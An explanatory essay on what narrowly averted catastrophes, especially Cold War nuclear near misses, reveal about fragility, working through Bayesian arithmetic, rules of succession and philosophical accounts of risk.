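# What Narrowly Averted Catastrophes Show About How Fragile the World Is

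## What a near miss is, and two ways to read one

A near miss is an event that could have ended in catastrophe but did not, partly by chance. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators collect reports of near misses because serious accidents are too rare to teach them all they need to know. Historians and risk researchers also apply the term to larger events, above all to the Cold War false alarms and crises that might have led to nuclear war. Some of these events bear on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers can't study that risk by waiting for many such disasters and counting them, so near misses make up much of the evidence. Some people who study this evidence conclude that the world is more fragile than it looks, because disaster came so close, while others conclude that its defences work, because disaster was averted.

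Official definitions differ on how much it matters why harm was avoided. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Airborne conflicts (Airprox)* (2025) defines a near collision as a situation in which two aircraft's distance, positions and speed potentially threaten their safety, whatever kept them apart. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), an American report on medical error, counts harm that a patient escaped through chance, prevention or mitigation as a near miss. This includes both a wrong dose that a nurse catches and one that the patient happens to tolerate.

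The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics classifies near midair collisions by why the aircraft didn't collide. One grade covers encounters in which chance, rather than a pilot's action, prevented the collision; a gap of under 100 feet counts as critical. Another covers encounters that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, usually with a gap of under 500 feet. A third covers aircraft whose direction and altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. All three count as near midair collisions, but they are very different evidence about how safe flying is.

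*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post on global risks, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of event. In the first, some but not all of the conditions for a catastrophe coincided. In the second, a "miraculous salvation", the disaster was on its way and a fluke stopped it, as when a bullet sticks in the barrel of a gun. Catastrophe was much more likely in the case of the bullet.

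Two more terms help to distinguish such cases. A challenge is any event that tests the defences, whatever its outcome, such as a false alarm, a crisis or an equipment failure. A barrier is anything that can stop a challenge from becoming a catastrophe, such as a device, a rule or a person's judgment. The Institute of Medicine observed that in health care the only barrier is often the individual professional, who detects and prevents potential harm all day, sometimes without being aware of it. When a barrier stops a challenge by a wide margin, chance had little to do with the result, so the event is not a near miss.

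### How often trouble comes, and how often it ends badly

The risk of catastrophe depends on how often challenges arise (r) and the chance that a given challenge ends in catastrophe (p). The risk per year is roughly r times p, as long as the product is small.

Suppose Anna and Ben both cycle to work. Anna rides through a city centre, where a car pulls out in front of her about 100 times a year. She rides slowly and has good brakes, so only one such encounter in 1,000 would end in a serious crash. Ben takes a fast country road, where a car pulls out in front of him only twice a year, but at his speed one encounter in 20 would end in a serious crash. Multiplying the yearly number of encounters, r, by the chance that one ends in a serious crash, p, gives 100 × 1/1,000 for Anna and 2 × 1/20 for Ben. Both equal 0.1, or about one serious crash in ten years. Someone who counted only the encounters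 would wrongly conclude that Anna's ride was fifty times as dangerous as Ben's. The remedies also differ, since a quieter route would lower r for Anna, while better brakes would lower p for Ben.

Fragility here means a high risk of catastrophe, whether because challenges are frequent (high r) or because the defences are weak (high p). This distinction explains much of the disagreement about near misses. A safety engineer who knows p from long accident records will treat a rise in close calls as a rise in r, which is bad news. An observer who has no idea of p and watches a hundred challenges pass without harm has some reason to think that p is low, which is good news. Both are reasoning correctly from what they know. Near misses involving nuclear war are harder to interpret because there is no record of disasters from which to learn p, and the record of challenges is incomplete.

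### The dispute over the nuclear record

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, set out the disagreement as a dialogue in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned with existential risk write. He had noticed that people in his circle fell into two camps over the history of nuclear weapons. The pessimists, with whom he sided, saw many near misses and governments that did plainly dangerous things, such as setting up a "dead hand" system for retaliation. They concluded that people probably cannot handle extremely dangerous technology. The optimists pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that none had detonated by accident, which was the best result anyone could have asked for. The question came up because the two camps also disagreed about AI. Optimists tended to put the probability of an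 existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and pessimists at 40 to 80 per cent.

Much of the dialogue concerns which facts should count. The optimist distrusts stories, because somebody will always call any episode a near-disaster. Many of the alarming ones come from *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's book on American nuclear planning, which the optimist regards as the work of an activist. The optimist would rather look at questions people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons states would fire in anger over the next fifty years and how many people would die from them. The answer to both was zero, so a pessimist would have lost money. Shlegeris grants this but thinks he would have won most of the other bets, such as whether someone would build a doomsday machine or whether countries would take particular measures against accidental war. The optimist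 answers that those bets don't concern what anyone cares about.

The choice of bets is also open to challenge. A commenter on the dialogue listed the treaties that limited nuclear arsenals, the international inspection regime, and the countries that gave up their weapons or programmes, including South Africa and several former Soviet republics. A pessimist who bet every year against any such step would have lost in some years. The record of conduct is therefore mixed, and a list of the worst episodes gives a one-sided view of it.

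Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly agreed with the optimist in a comment on Shlegeris's dialogue. He argued that the lack of really bad failures so far implies that some "filter" makes them unlikely, though he accepted that nobody knows what the filter is. He thought there was probably a reason why past accidents could not have been far worse, and that pessimists see no such reason because people have not found it. He applied the argument mainly to accidents, which nearly everyone has an interest in preventing, and much less to deliberate conflict, since the Second World War killed about 2 per cent of humanity.

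Evidence could test part of Shah's claim. He wrote that if COVID-19 turned out to be a failure of biosecurity, the filter would have to be much weaker than he had supposed, and he would change his mind substantially. But nobody can inspect a filter that hasn't been identified. It might be leaders' caution when the stakes are high, some physical limit on how far accidents spread, or a habit of cooperation between particular governments. Each of these would protect against some future dangers and not others. Until someone identifies the filter, the clean record is evidence that something worked in the past, but much weaker evidence that it will work against a new technology.

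In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations learn from rare events and asked whether a near collision in the air is evidence of danger or of safety. It can be read as danger because the aircraft came too close, or as safety because they avoided a collision, which is what the system exists to achieve. An airline that focuses on how close the aircraft came will look for faults, but it has little reason to do so if it focuses on the avoided collision.

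March and colleagues reviewed two strategies for organisations with so little history to go on. One is to experience the rare event more richly by drawing much more detail from it. The other is to simulate experience by working out what could have happened. They did not promise that either would produce valid knowledge. Still, both strategies examine how an escape occurred, which is the information missing from Shah's filter.

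### Weighing evidence with odds

Bayes's rule describes how a piece of evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose you want to know whether your neighbours are at home. They are at home at this time about one day in four, so the odds are 1 to 3. You then see that their porch light is on. It is on 90 per cent of the time when they are at home and 30 per cent of the time when they are out, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by 3 gives 1 to 1, so the probability that they are at home has risen from 25 to 50 per cent.

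Now suppose that the light runs on a timer and is on 90 per cent of the time whether they are in or out. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so seeing the light should not change your estimate of whether they are in. Even a fact that fits a hypothesis perfectly is no evidence for it if it fits the rival hypothesis equally well.

Shlegeris says that his worldview "loses fewer Bayes points", meaning that it is penalised less for having given low probabilities to things that then happened. He guesses that in 1945 he might have given a 30 per cent chance to no nuclear weapon being fired. If an optimist would have said 90 per cent (a figure chosen here for illustration), the fact that none was fired favours the optimist by a ratio of 3. But Shlegeris also thinks that he would have given 30 per cent to several reckless acts to which the optimist would have given 5 per cent. Each of these favours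 Shlegeris by a ratio of 6, so one alone would more than cancel the optimist's advantage.

The result depends heavily on that remembered 30 per cent. In the dialogue, the optimist replies that writers of the time such as Bertrand Russell seem to have thought peace very unlikely, and Shlegeris concedes the point. If the pessimist of 1945 had said 5 per cent, the clean record would favour the optimist by a factor of 18, and it would take two reckless acts to outweigh it. Even that count treats the two acts as independent evidence, but governments that are reckless in one matter are likely to be reckless in another.

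It also matters which hypotheses the bets compare. Reckless acts are good evidence that people behave recklessly, but Shah claims that something filters out the worst results even so. The acts are about equally likely in a reckless world with such a filter and in one without it, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Telling those two worlds apart requires looking at the outcomes or, better, at whatever stopped the trouble each time.

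Shah used the same arithmetic to show how strong each camp's evidence would have to be. In another comment on the dialogue, he started from a 0.1 per cent chance that an accident with a given powerful technology would directly cause human extinction. Getting from there to his own figure of about 10 per cent for AI requires multiplying the odds by roughly 100. Reaching 50 per cent takes a factor of about 1,000, and 90 per cent nearly 10,000. Both sides therefore already agree that the evidence of danger is strong, and a pessimist who cites another story of incompetence has to show that Shah's 10 per cent does not already account for it. Shah said that the numbers were illustrative and that he had not reached his view by calculation, and a different starting probability would change every factor.

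### A good outcome and a safe system

A safe system has a low chance of catastrophe each time it faces a challenge, but an unsafe system can easily produce a single good outcome too. A system that fails one challenge in ten will get through any particular challenge 90 per cent of the time, and a system that fails one in a thousand will do so 99.9 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio between them after one success is 1.11, so one success is almost no help in telling a dangerous system from one that is a hundred times safer.

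A commenter on Shlegeris's dialogue used poker to explain the difference between skill and luck. Calling someone good at poker means that some underlying quality made them win and will make them likely to win again, whereas someone who won last week's game by chance was lucky. Observers can't see skill directly and have to infer it from the games, and the same is true of humanity's skill with dangerous technology. *Learning in a noisy world*, a study of how people learn from misleading results, calls it a lucky success when an ineffective way of acting happens to work, and an unlucky failure when an effective one happens not to. People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by its result and overlook the risk that was present, and experimenters have measured this bias in the case of near misses.

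Lucky successes can also make a system worse. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes "normalization of deviance", in which a risky practice becomes routine because nothing bad seems to follow from it. Its example is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran through a metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000. MacIver's *Skirting the edge of disaster* offers a more general mechanism. People repair an important system when it breaks and load more onto it when it has spare capacity, so it stays near the point of failure. On this account, a run of good outcomes encourages people to use up the safety margin that produced them. MacIver proposes treating a near miss as a fault to be fixed, so that repairs begin before anything breaks. His argument is a sketch without data, and it applies best where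 people can see spare capacity and have a use for it.

To judge future risk from a near miss, then, we need to know what stopped the challenge and whether it would do so again. Suppose Ben narrowly avoids a car on his way to work. If his brakes held, he has some evidence that they work, but if the other car happened to stall, he has learned that the road is dangerous and that nothing of his own protected him. He arrives unhurt in both cases, and each counts as one near miss.

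Different kinds of evidence help with different parts of this problem. Once someone has stated r and p under each hypothesis, probability theory can be used to calculate how strongly an escape counts as evidence. It also helps catch mistakes in combining several small chances, but it cannot supply the values of r and p. Experiments on judgment can show how people misread escapes, but they don't measure real danger. Aviation and other industries have had both near misses and disasters, so analysts there can check whether near misses predict disasters. For nuclear weapons, historians can sometimes establish from archives which barrier held and by how much. Experts also estimate the nuclear risk numerically, but there is no disaster record, and the estimates depend on their assumptions. Incidents with AI systems are also evidence, but the technology changes within months, so a barrier that held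 once may face a very different challenge the next time.

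## What probability theory says about one near miss and about many

By Bayes's rule, a near miss can be bad news or good news, depending on which hypotheses people compare and what they already knew. For example, people might live in either a sturdy world or a fragile one. In the sturdy world, a challenge comes in 10 per cent of decades, and 1 per cent of challenges end in catastrophe. In the fragile world, those figures are 50 per cent and 20 per cent. The inhabitants don't know which world they live in, but they initially give the fragile one a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. For simplicity, each decade contains at most one challenge, and any challenge that the world survives counts as a near miss.

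A near miss requires both a challenge and an escape, so its probability in a given decade is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099 in the sturdy world and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 in the fragile one. The table adds the other two possible outcomes and shows the probability the inhabitants should assign to living in the fragile world after each outcome.

| Outcome of one decade | Sturdy world | Fragile world | Belief in the fragile world afterwards |
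|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0.90 | 0.50 | 12% |
| Near miss | 0.099 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.10 | 96% |

The near miss is about four times as probable in the fragile world as in the other (0.40 / 0.099 = 4.04). It therefore moves the inhabitants' odds of living in the fragile world from 1:4 to roughly even, which raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe in the next decade, averaged over the two worlds, rises from 2.1 to 5.1 per cent.

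### When the same escape is good news

Suppose instead that the inhabitants already knew about the challenge. Their 20 per cent belief in the fragile world already reflects it, so they learn only that the world survived. The chance of survival was 0.99 in the sturdy world and 0.80 in the fragile one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.81. Their belief in the fragile world falls to about 17 per cent.

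The two calculations are consistent. News of a challenge multiplies the odds on the fragile world by 0.50 / 0.10 = 5, and news of the escape multiplies them by about 0.81, for a combined factor of 4.04. Someone who reads in a newly opened archive about a false alarm forty years ago learns both facts at once and should, on balance, worry more. But people who followed a public crisis from day to day had already taken the challenge into account, so its peaceful end should reassure them a little.

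The result also depends on how often challenges in the fragile world end in catastrophe. If 90 per cent do, the probability of a near miss there is only 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, about half of what it is in the sturdy world. A near miss then lowers belief in the fragile world to about 11 per cent. Although this fragile world is far more dangerous than the original one, a near miss counts against it because its inhabitants would probably not have escaped. With these figures, a near miss changes from evidence for the fragile world to evidence against it once more than about 80 per cent of that world's challenges end in catastrophe.

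Whether a near miss should cause alarm therefore depends on the rival hypotheses and on what the observer knew beforehand. In *Interpreting Near Misses*, Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggests that this is why safety professionals, who have a rough idea of p, and workers, who don't, so often misunderstand each other. The workers may reason that they have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times without an explosion. Sandman calls this reasoning natural and rational, but he had found no study that tested his explanation for the misunderstanding.

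Sandman also suggests a check on hindsight. After a tank explodes, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some, so he asks whether that tank had more of them than the tanks that didn't explode. If it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the near misses were no warning about that tank in particular.

A run of near misses does not make an accident "overdue", just as a roulette number does not become due because it hasn't come up all night. Believing otherwise is a common reason for alarm. In the example, the near miss raised the estimated risk because it was evidence about which world the inhabitants lived in, but it did not change how dangerous the next challenge was.

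### Many escapes and an unknown p

If each challenge independently has the same chance p of ending in catastrophe, the probability of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten challenges that everyone knew about would leave the sturdy world standing 90 per cent of the time and the fragile world, with its original 20 per cent chance of catastrophe per challenge, only 11 per cent of the time. Surviving all ten would reduce the probability that the world is fragile from 20 to 3 per cent.

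If the inhabitants instead had no advance knowledge and saw one near miss in each of ten successive decades, they would multiply the odds by 4.04 ten times and become practically certain that they lived in the fragile world. But that world does not explain the record well either, since its defences would probably have failed at least once. A third world, in which challenges come in half of all decades but only 1 per cent of challenges end in catastrophe, makes the record about eight times as probable as the fragile world does. Because the inhabitants had considered only two worlds, they could not infer frequent challenges without also inferring weak defences.

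One way around this is to let p take any value from 0 to 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the method in the 18th century while asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) recounts how Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, putting each one back, and getting white every time. He began with a uniform prior, treating every possible fraction of black balls as equally plausible before the first draw.

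For near misses, a black ball is a catastrophe and p is the fraction of black balls. After n escapes, each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it gave of surviving that long. The average value of p is then

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The top one equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the bottom one 1/(n + 1). Ten escapes give an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, and sixty give 1/62, or 1.6 per cent.

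A related formula gives an upper limit on p, the value at which n escapes in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance. That value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster in the operating theatre. After 60 escapes, the limit is about 5 per cent. After ten, the approximation gives 30 per cent, but the exact limit is 26 per cent.

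The limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's "cautious" limit for the false-positive rate made it look less likely that she was ill. It gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, whereas the average estimate of that rate gave 5.3 per cent.

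### How much depends on the prior

Laplace's starting point, a uniform prior, is hard to defend for rare disasters because it puts half of its weight on values of p above 50 per cent. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a forum post, points out that this prior also makes p no more likely to lie between 0 and 0.0001 than between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many events, such as those that happen only in rare edge cases, have probabilities in the lower range.

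Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give very different answers. Winkler and colleagues compared several for a record of ten trials and zero events. They calculated the limit that p has a 95 per cent chance of falling below, which ranged from arbitrarily close to zero up to 24 per cent, depending on the prior. They concluded that such an analysis cannot be called objective and that analysts should put what they know into the prior.

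In their main example, a standard contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's. But someone who initially expected the two agents to be about equally risky, with a 95 per cent chance that the new one was no more than five times as risky, would put the upper limit at 0.11 per cent after seeing the same results.

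The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also allowed for the possibility that the event never happens. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes his rule, which puts the chance of a failure after n successes at 1/(n + 2)² instead of 1/(n + 2). Giving half of the initial belief to p = 0 and spreading the rest uniformly produces the same result. After ten escapes, the estimate is 0.7 per cent, a twelfth of Laplace's. Whether it is reasonable to give perfect safety that much initial belief depends on the system and cannot be determined from ten escapes.

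### Why a bare count adds so little

The yearly risk is r times p. If n challenges came in T years, the natural estimate of r is n/T. Multiplying it by Laplace's estimate of p gives

yearly risk ≈ (n/T) × 1/(n + 2) = (1/T) × n/(n + 2)

Once n is more than a handful, n/(n + 2) is close to 1, so the yearly risk is close to 1/T. For a record of 75 years, ten near misses give 1.1 per cent a year and sixty give 1.3 per cent. Each extra near miss raises the estimate of r but, because the world survived it, lowers the estimate of p by almost the same proportion, so the estimated yearly risk barely changes.

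We can reach nearly the same figure without counting challenges. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) look for a way to forecast events over time, where nothing separates one trial from the next. They imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as a single trial gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52 per cent. As the decade is divided into more trials, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the number of trials: after T years without the event, the chance of t more years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). After 75 years without the event, this puts the risk for the next year at 1/76, or 1.3 per cent.

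Ord also arrives at about 1/T for an object that fails at a constant but unknown rate, assuming every rate up to some maximum was equally plausible at the start. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three calculations start from near-ignorance and rely mainly on the fact that the event hasn't happened. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula in effect adds one imaginary occurrence to the record. It overstates the risk when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

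A clean record of T years also rules out little on either side of an annual risk of 1/T. If the risk is 1/T a year, the chance of getting through T years is about 37 per cent, so survival would not be surprising. The same figure appears in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examined an argument that a particle collider was safe. Physicists had reasoned that natural collisions would have destroyed the Moon long ago if they could create a certain dangerous form of matter. But their stated limits on the risk corresponded to one expected disaster over the Moon's lifetime. At that level of risk, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival was not clear evidence against a risk that high.

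A count of near misses becomes useful once we have outside knowledge of p. Suppose comparable systems have already faced 100 challenges, one of which ended in catastrophe. The estimate of p after n further escapes is then 1/(100 + n). Ten near misses in 75 years would give a yearly risk of 0.12 per cent, and sixty would give 0.5 per cent, about four times as much. Sandman's safety professionals are in this position. If the outside knowledge is weak compared with the number of new escapes, the estimate of yearly risk moves back towards 1/T.

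How close each near miss came to catastrophe can matter more than how many there were. Suppose one world's record contains ten crises that each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and another's contains sixty that each had a 0.1 per cent chance. On average, the crises in the first world would produce one catastrophe and those in the second 0.06, so the second world is much safer despite having six times as many near misses.

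When an industry has had both accidents and near accidents, statisticians can estimate the grades together. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014) did this for offshore well blowouts in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*. Their model links how often each kind of outcome occurs, and they reported better results than with conventional methods. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the grades have to come from studying how each challenge unfolded.

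More detail doesn't always make the estimate more precise, however. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) considered the risk that a spacecraft explodes as it re-enters the atmosphere. Five European cargo craft had re-entered without exploding. Starting from prior judgments about the component failures that could lead to an explosion, the analysis gave an average risk of 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the true value lay between 2 and 25 per cent. Simulations showed that, for this system, observing further re-entries in detail would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

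### Ten cases at 25 per cent

Julia Galef raised a related puzzle with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), an episode of her podcast Rationally Speaking. She said she would have put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 25 per cent in many of the Cold War's near misses. Her examples were the Cuban Missile Crisis and the actions of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer whom many people credit with preventing a nuclear launch. With so many chances that high, it would be surprising that no nuclear war happened, so she doubted her ability to judge the cases. Ord agreed that a very high combined probability suggests something is wrong with the estimates. He thought it extremely difficult to assign probabilities to events whose outcome is known, and said very little had been written on how to do it.

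Galef didn't say how many cases she had in mind. If there were ten independent cases, each with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent.

The simplest explanation is that Galef's estimates are too high. If the true chance of catastrophe had been 1 per cent each time, the world would have had a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten cases, which is 16 times the chance implied by her estimates. No hypothesis can make survival more than about 18 times as likely as hers does, because hers already gives it a 5.6 per cent chance. This is strong evidence against the 25 per cent figure, but someone with very good independent reasons for it could still keep it.

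A mistake in Galef's method would probably affect all ten estimates together. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) offers a way to handle this kind of doubt. It concerns scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion, and argues that the figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe if unsound)

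If the reasoning behind a reported risk of one in a billion has one chance in 1,000 of being unsound, and catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 in that case, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Allowing for error raises a very low estimate of risk but can also lower a high one. Suppose, for illustration, that Galef is 60 per cent confident in her way of judging crises and thinks that, if it is unsound, the true chance of war was 1 per cent in each crisis. The probability of surviving all ten is then 0.6 × 0.056 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 40 per cent, so the clean record is no longer surprising. Given that record, she should lower her confidence in the method from 60 to about 9 per cent and put the chance of war in the next such crisis at about 3 per cent.

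None of this shows which of the ten cases she overestimated. If one of them carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other nine carried a risk of 1 per cent each, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of surviving them all. A historian with good evidence that one particular crisis was extremely dangerous has little reason to retract that judgement because the combined risk of all ten seemed too high.

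Another explanation is that the cases were not independent. Galef's two examples overlap, because Arkhipov made his decision during the Cuban Missile Crisis. If she included the danger on his submarine in the danger of the crisis, she counted it twice. If ten stories turn out to describe only five separate episodes, the calculated chance of surviving them all rises from 5.6 to 24 per cent.

The cases may also have shared a barrier. Suppose survival depended entirely on whether the leaders of the period were cautious, with a 75 per cent chance that they were. Cautious leaders would get through every crisis, and incautious ones would fail in the first. Each crisis, considered on its own, would carry a 25 per cent risk, yet the chance of surviving all ten would be 75 per cent. Surviving the first would show that the leaders were cautious, so the other nine would then carry no risk.

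Dependence between the crises resolves the puzzle only if Galef judged each crisis as though she knew nothing about the others. Her figures of 25 per cent for the later crises would then be too high, because they would leave out what the earlier escapes had shown. If 25 per cent is instead the chance of war in each crisis given that the world had survived all the earlier ones, then multiplying ten figures of 75 per cent is correct, whether or not the crises are independent.

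The last possibility is that the estimates were right and the world was lucky. A 5.6 per cent chance is slightly smaller than the chance of tossing four heads in a row, which happens often. If this explanation is right, the next crisis would still carry a 25 per cent risk of war. The risk would be lower if the estimates were too high, or if a lasting barrier shared by all the cases had prevented war. The good outcome alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Only survivors can look back at the record, and whether this observation selection effect weakens the evidence is a separate question.

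### What changes if people repair the system

So far, p has been the same for every challenge. In practice, people often replace a faulty device or rewrite a procedure after a scare. If the first of ten challenges carries a 25 per cent risk and the repairs after each scare cut the remaining risk by a tenth, the chance of surviving all ten is 17 per cent, three times what it would be without repairs. The eleventh challenge then carries a risk of about 9 per cent. If the repairs halve the risk each time, the chance of surviving all ten rises to 58 per cent, and the risk from the eleventh is close to zero. Repair is therefore another possible solution to Galef's puzzle, though it could not have reduced the risk from the first crisis.

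Repairs also undermine Laplace's formula, which assumes that every escape tested the same system. An escape in the first year of a record tested defences that may no longer exist. The present risk could be well below 1/(n + 2) if the repairs worked, or well above it if people responded to each escape by taking more risks, as in the normalization of deviance.

We cannot conclude from a lengthening record of survival alone that a system has improved. Ord distinguishes learning that an object is more robust than we thought (an evidential gain) from the object becoming more robust (a causal gain). The longer a radioactive atom of an unknown type lasts, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting, because it is more likely to be a stable type, even though the atom itself hasn't changed. Our estimate of how much longer an object will last can rise even while the object is wearing out, provided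 that its failure rate doesn't climb too fast. If the rate grows exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life, the effect disappears. To find out whether an object has become more robust, Ord suggests inspecting it closely or testing it repeatedly.

Engineers use models of "reliability growth" to relate a system's present unreliability to its operators' accumulated experience. But *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, from Idaho National Laboratory, observes that experience comes in different forms. After a major accident, investigators can sometimes identify earlier events that nobody recognised as warnings at the time. Such events add to the operators' years of experience without leading to any repair.

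In the example of the two worlds, repair can matter more than the change in belief. The near miss raised the probability of the fragile world from 20 to 50 per cent and the risk for the next decade from 2.1 to 5.1 per cent. Suppose the inhabitants find out what went wrong and cut the fragile world's p from 20 to 5 per cent. The risk for the next decade then falls to 1.3 per cent, below the 2.1 per cent before the near miss, even though they now have much more reason to think they live in the fragile world.

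## What "close" means: small changes and large chances

"It almost happened" can mean that a small change would have brought the event about, or that the event was probable. Suppose a lottery draws one number out of a million. The winning number is 482,917, and Carla holds 482,916. Her friends say she came close, and in the first sense they are right, since she would have won if one digit had been different. But her ticket had the same one-in-a-million chance as every other ticket, and missing by one digit doesn't improve her chances next week.

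A river that peaks just below its flood wall can be much less likely to flood than one that peaks well below its own. Last year the river in Upton peaked 10 centimetres below the top of the flood wall, while the river in Denby peaked a metre below. Upton's river comes from a controlled reservoir, and its yearly peak has a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of only 2 centimetres. Denby's river rises with storms, and its peak has a standard deviation of a metre. If the peaks follow a bell curve centred on last year's level, the chance of a flood depends on the gap divided by the standard deviation. For Upton that is 10/2 = 5, which gives a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million a year. For Denby it is 1/1 = 1, which gives 16 per cent, so Denby has the greater need for a higher wall.

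### Risk as distance and risk as probability

On the usual philosophical account, the risk of an outcome is its probability given the evidence. In *Risk* (2015), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposed a modal account instead, based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. He compares the actual world with the most similar possible world in which the bad outcome happens. The less that would have to change to reach that world, the higher the risk.

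Pritchard's article in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of Alex Honnold, who climbed the rock face of El Capitan without ropes. Honnold is so skilled that he was unlikely to die, but one slip would have killed him. Pritchard concludes that he took a huge risk and that probabilities don't capture this.

The two accounts often agree about near misses, because a probable disaster usually needs only a small change. They disagree about cases like Honnold's. Under the modal account, a climber comes close to death on every climb he completes. Under the probabilistic account, the danger depends on how often a climber of his ability slips. If that were once in 10,000 climbs (an invented figure), a thousand climbs would cause 0.1 deaths on average, even though a small slip would be fatal on any of them. The modal account provides no such estimate. Yang (2019) objects that its supporters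 have given no reason to care about modal risk at all.

### Three bombs and a wall

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) examines Pritchard's best-known argument, which compares two hidden bombs. One will explode only if six particular numbers come up in a lottery, at odds of 14 million to one. The other will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for both but judges the lottery bomb clearly riskier, because it would explode if a few balls fell differently.

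Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people which of the two bombs they would rather have faced. Fifty-five chose the one that depended on the horse, the football and the Queen, and 17 chose the lottery bomb. Yet when asked about the risk of an explosion, most said it was equal, and only about one in three thought the lottery bomb riskier. People may also have doubted the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 on something like the football result alone, and three independent events at those odds would all happen about once in 125 billion tries. Anyone who sensed this had a reason based on ordinary probability to fear the lottery bomb more.

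A third bomb poses a problem for Pritchard's modal account. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 are drawn, and the odds against that are about a billion to one. An explosion is about 80 times less probable than with the first lottery bomb, but it would still require only a few balls to fall differently. The modal account therefore rates the two lottery bombs as equally risky.

Ebert and colleagues mainly object that the modal account does little to help people make decisions. Someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia may wonder whether it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal account makes the risk as high as it can be, because no world is more like the actual world than the actual world itself. They therefore can't judge the risk to be low without also judging that there is no asbestos. Pritchard answers that people have to estimate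 modal risk from limited evidence, as they do with any other fact about the world, and can reasonably get it wrong. Smith replies that this doesn't help the person drilling, who wants to know whether the risk is low precisely because they can't tell whether there is asbestos.

The same feature makes the modal account a poor guide to past accidents. Under that account, any disaster that happened was by definition at maximum risk of happening. A bad result would therefore prove that the risk had been high, and outcome bias would not be a mistake.

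Ebert and colleagues suggest replacing closeness with normality. On their "normic" account, an outcome is risky if it could happen without anything that calls for a special explanation. Any set of lottery numbers can come up in the normal course of things, but a ten-goal win by the worst team would need explaining. They accept that this account is incomplete, since it also fails to separate the two lottery bombs. They favour a pluralist view that keeps both the probabilistic and normic accounts of risk and drops the modal one. On this view, the disaster in a near miss could be improbable and still have needed nothing out of the ordinary to cause it.

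Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, object that pluralists still have to explain when to use each notion. They also point out that risks add up. A bet you lose if a die lands on five or six is riskier than one you lose only on a six, but the two bets are equally risky on the modal and normic accounts. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting the normic account avoids some of these criticisms.

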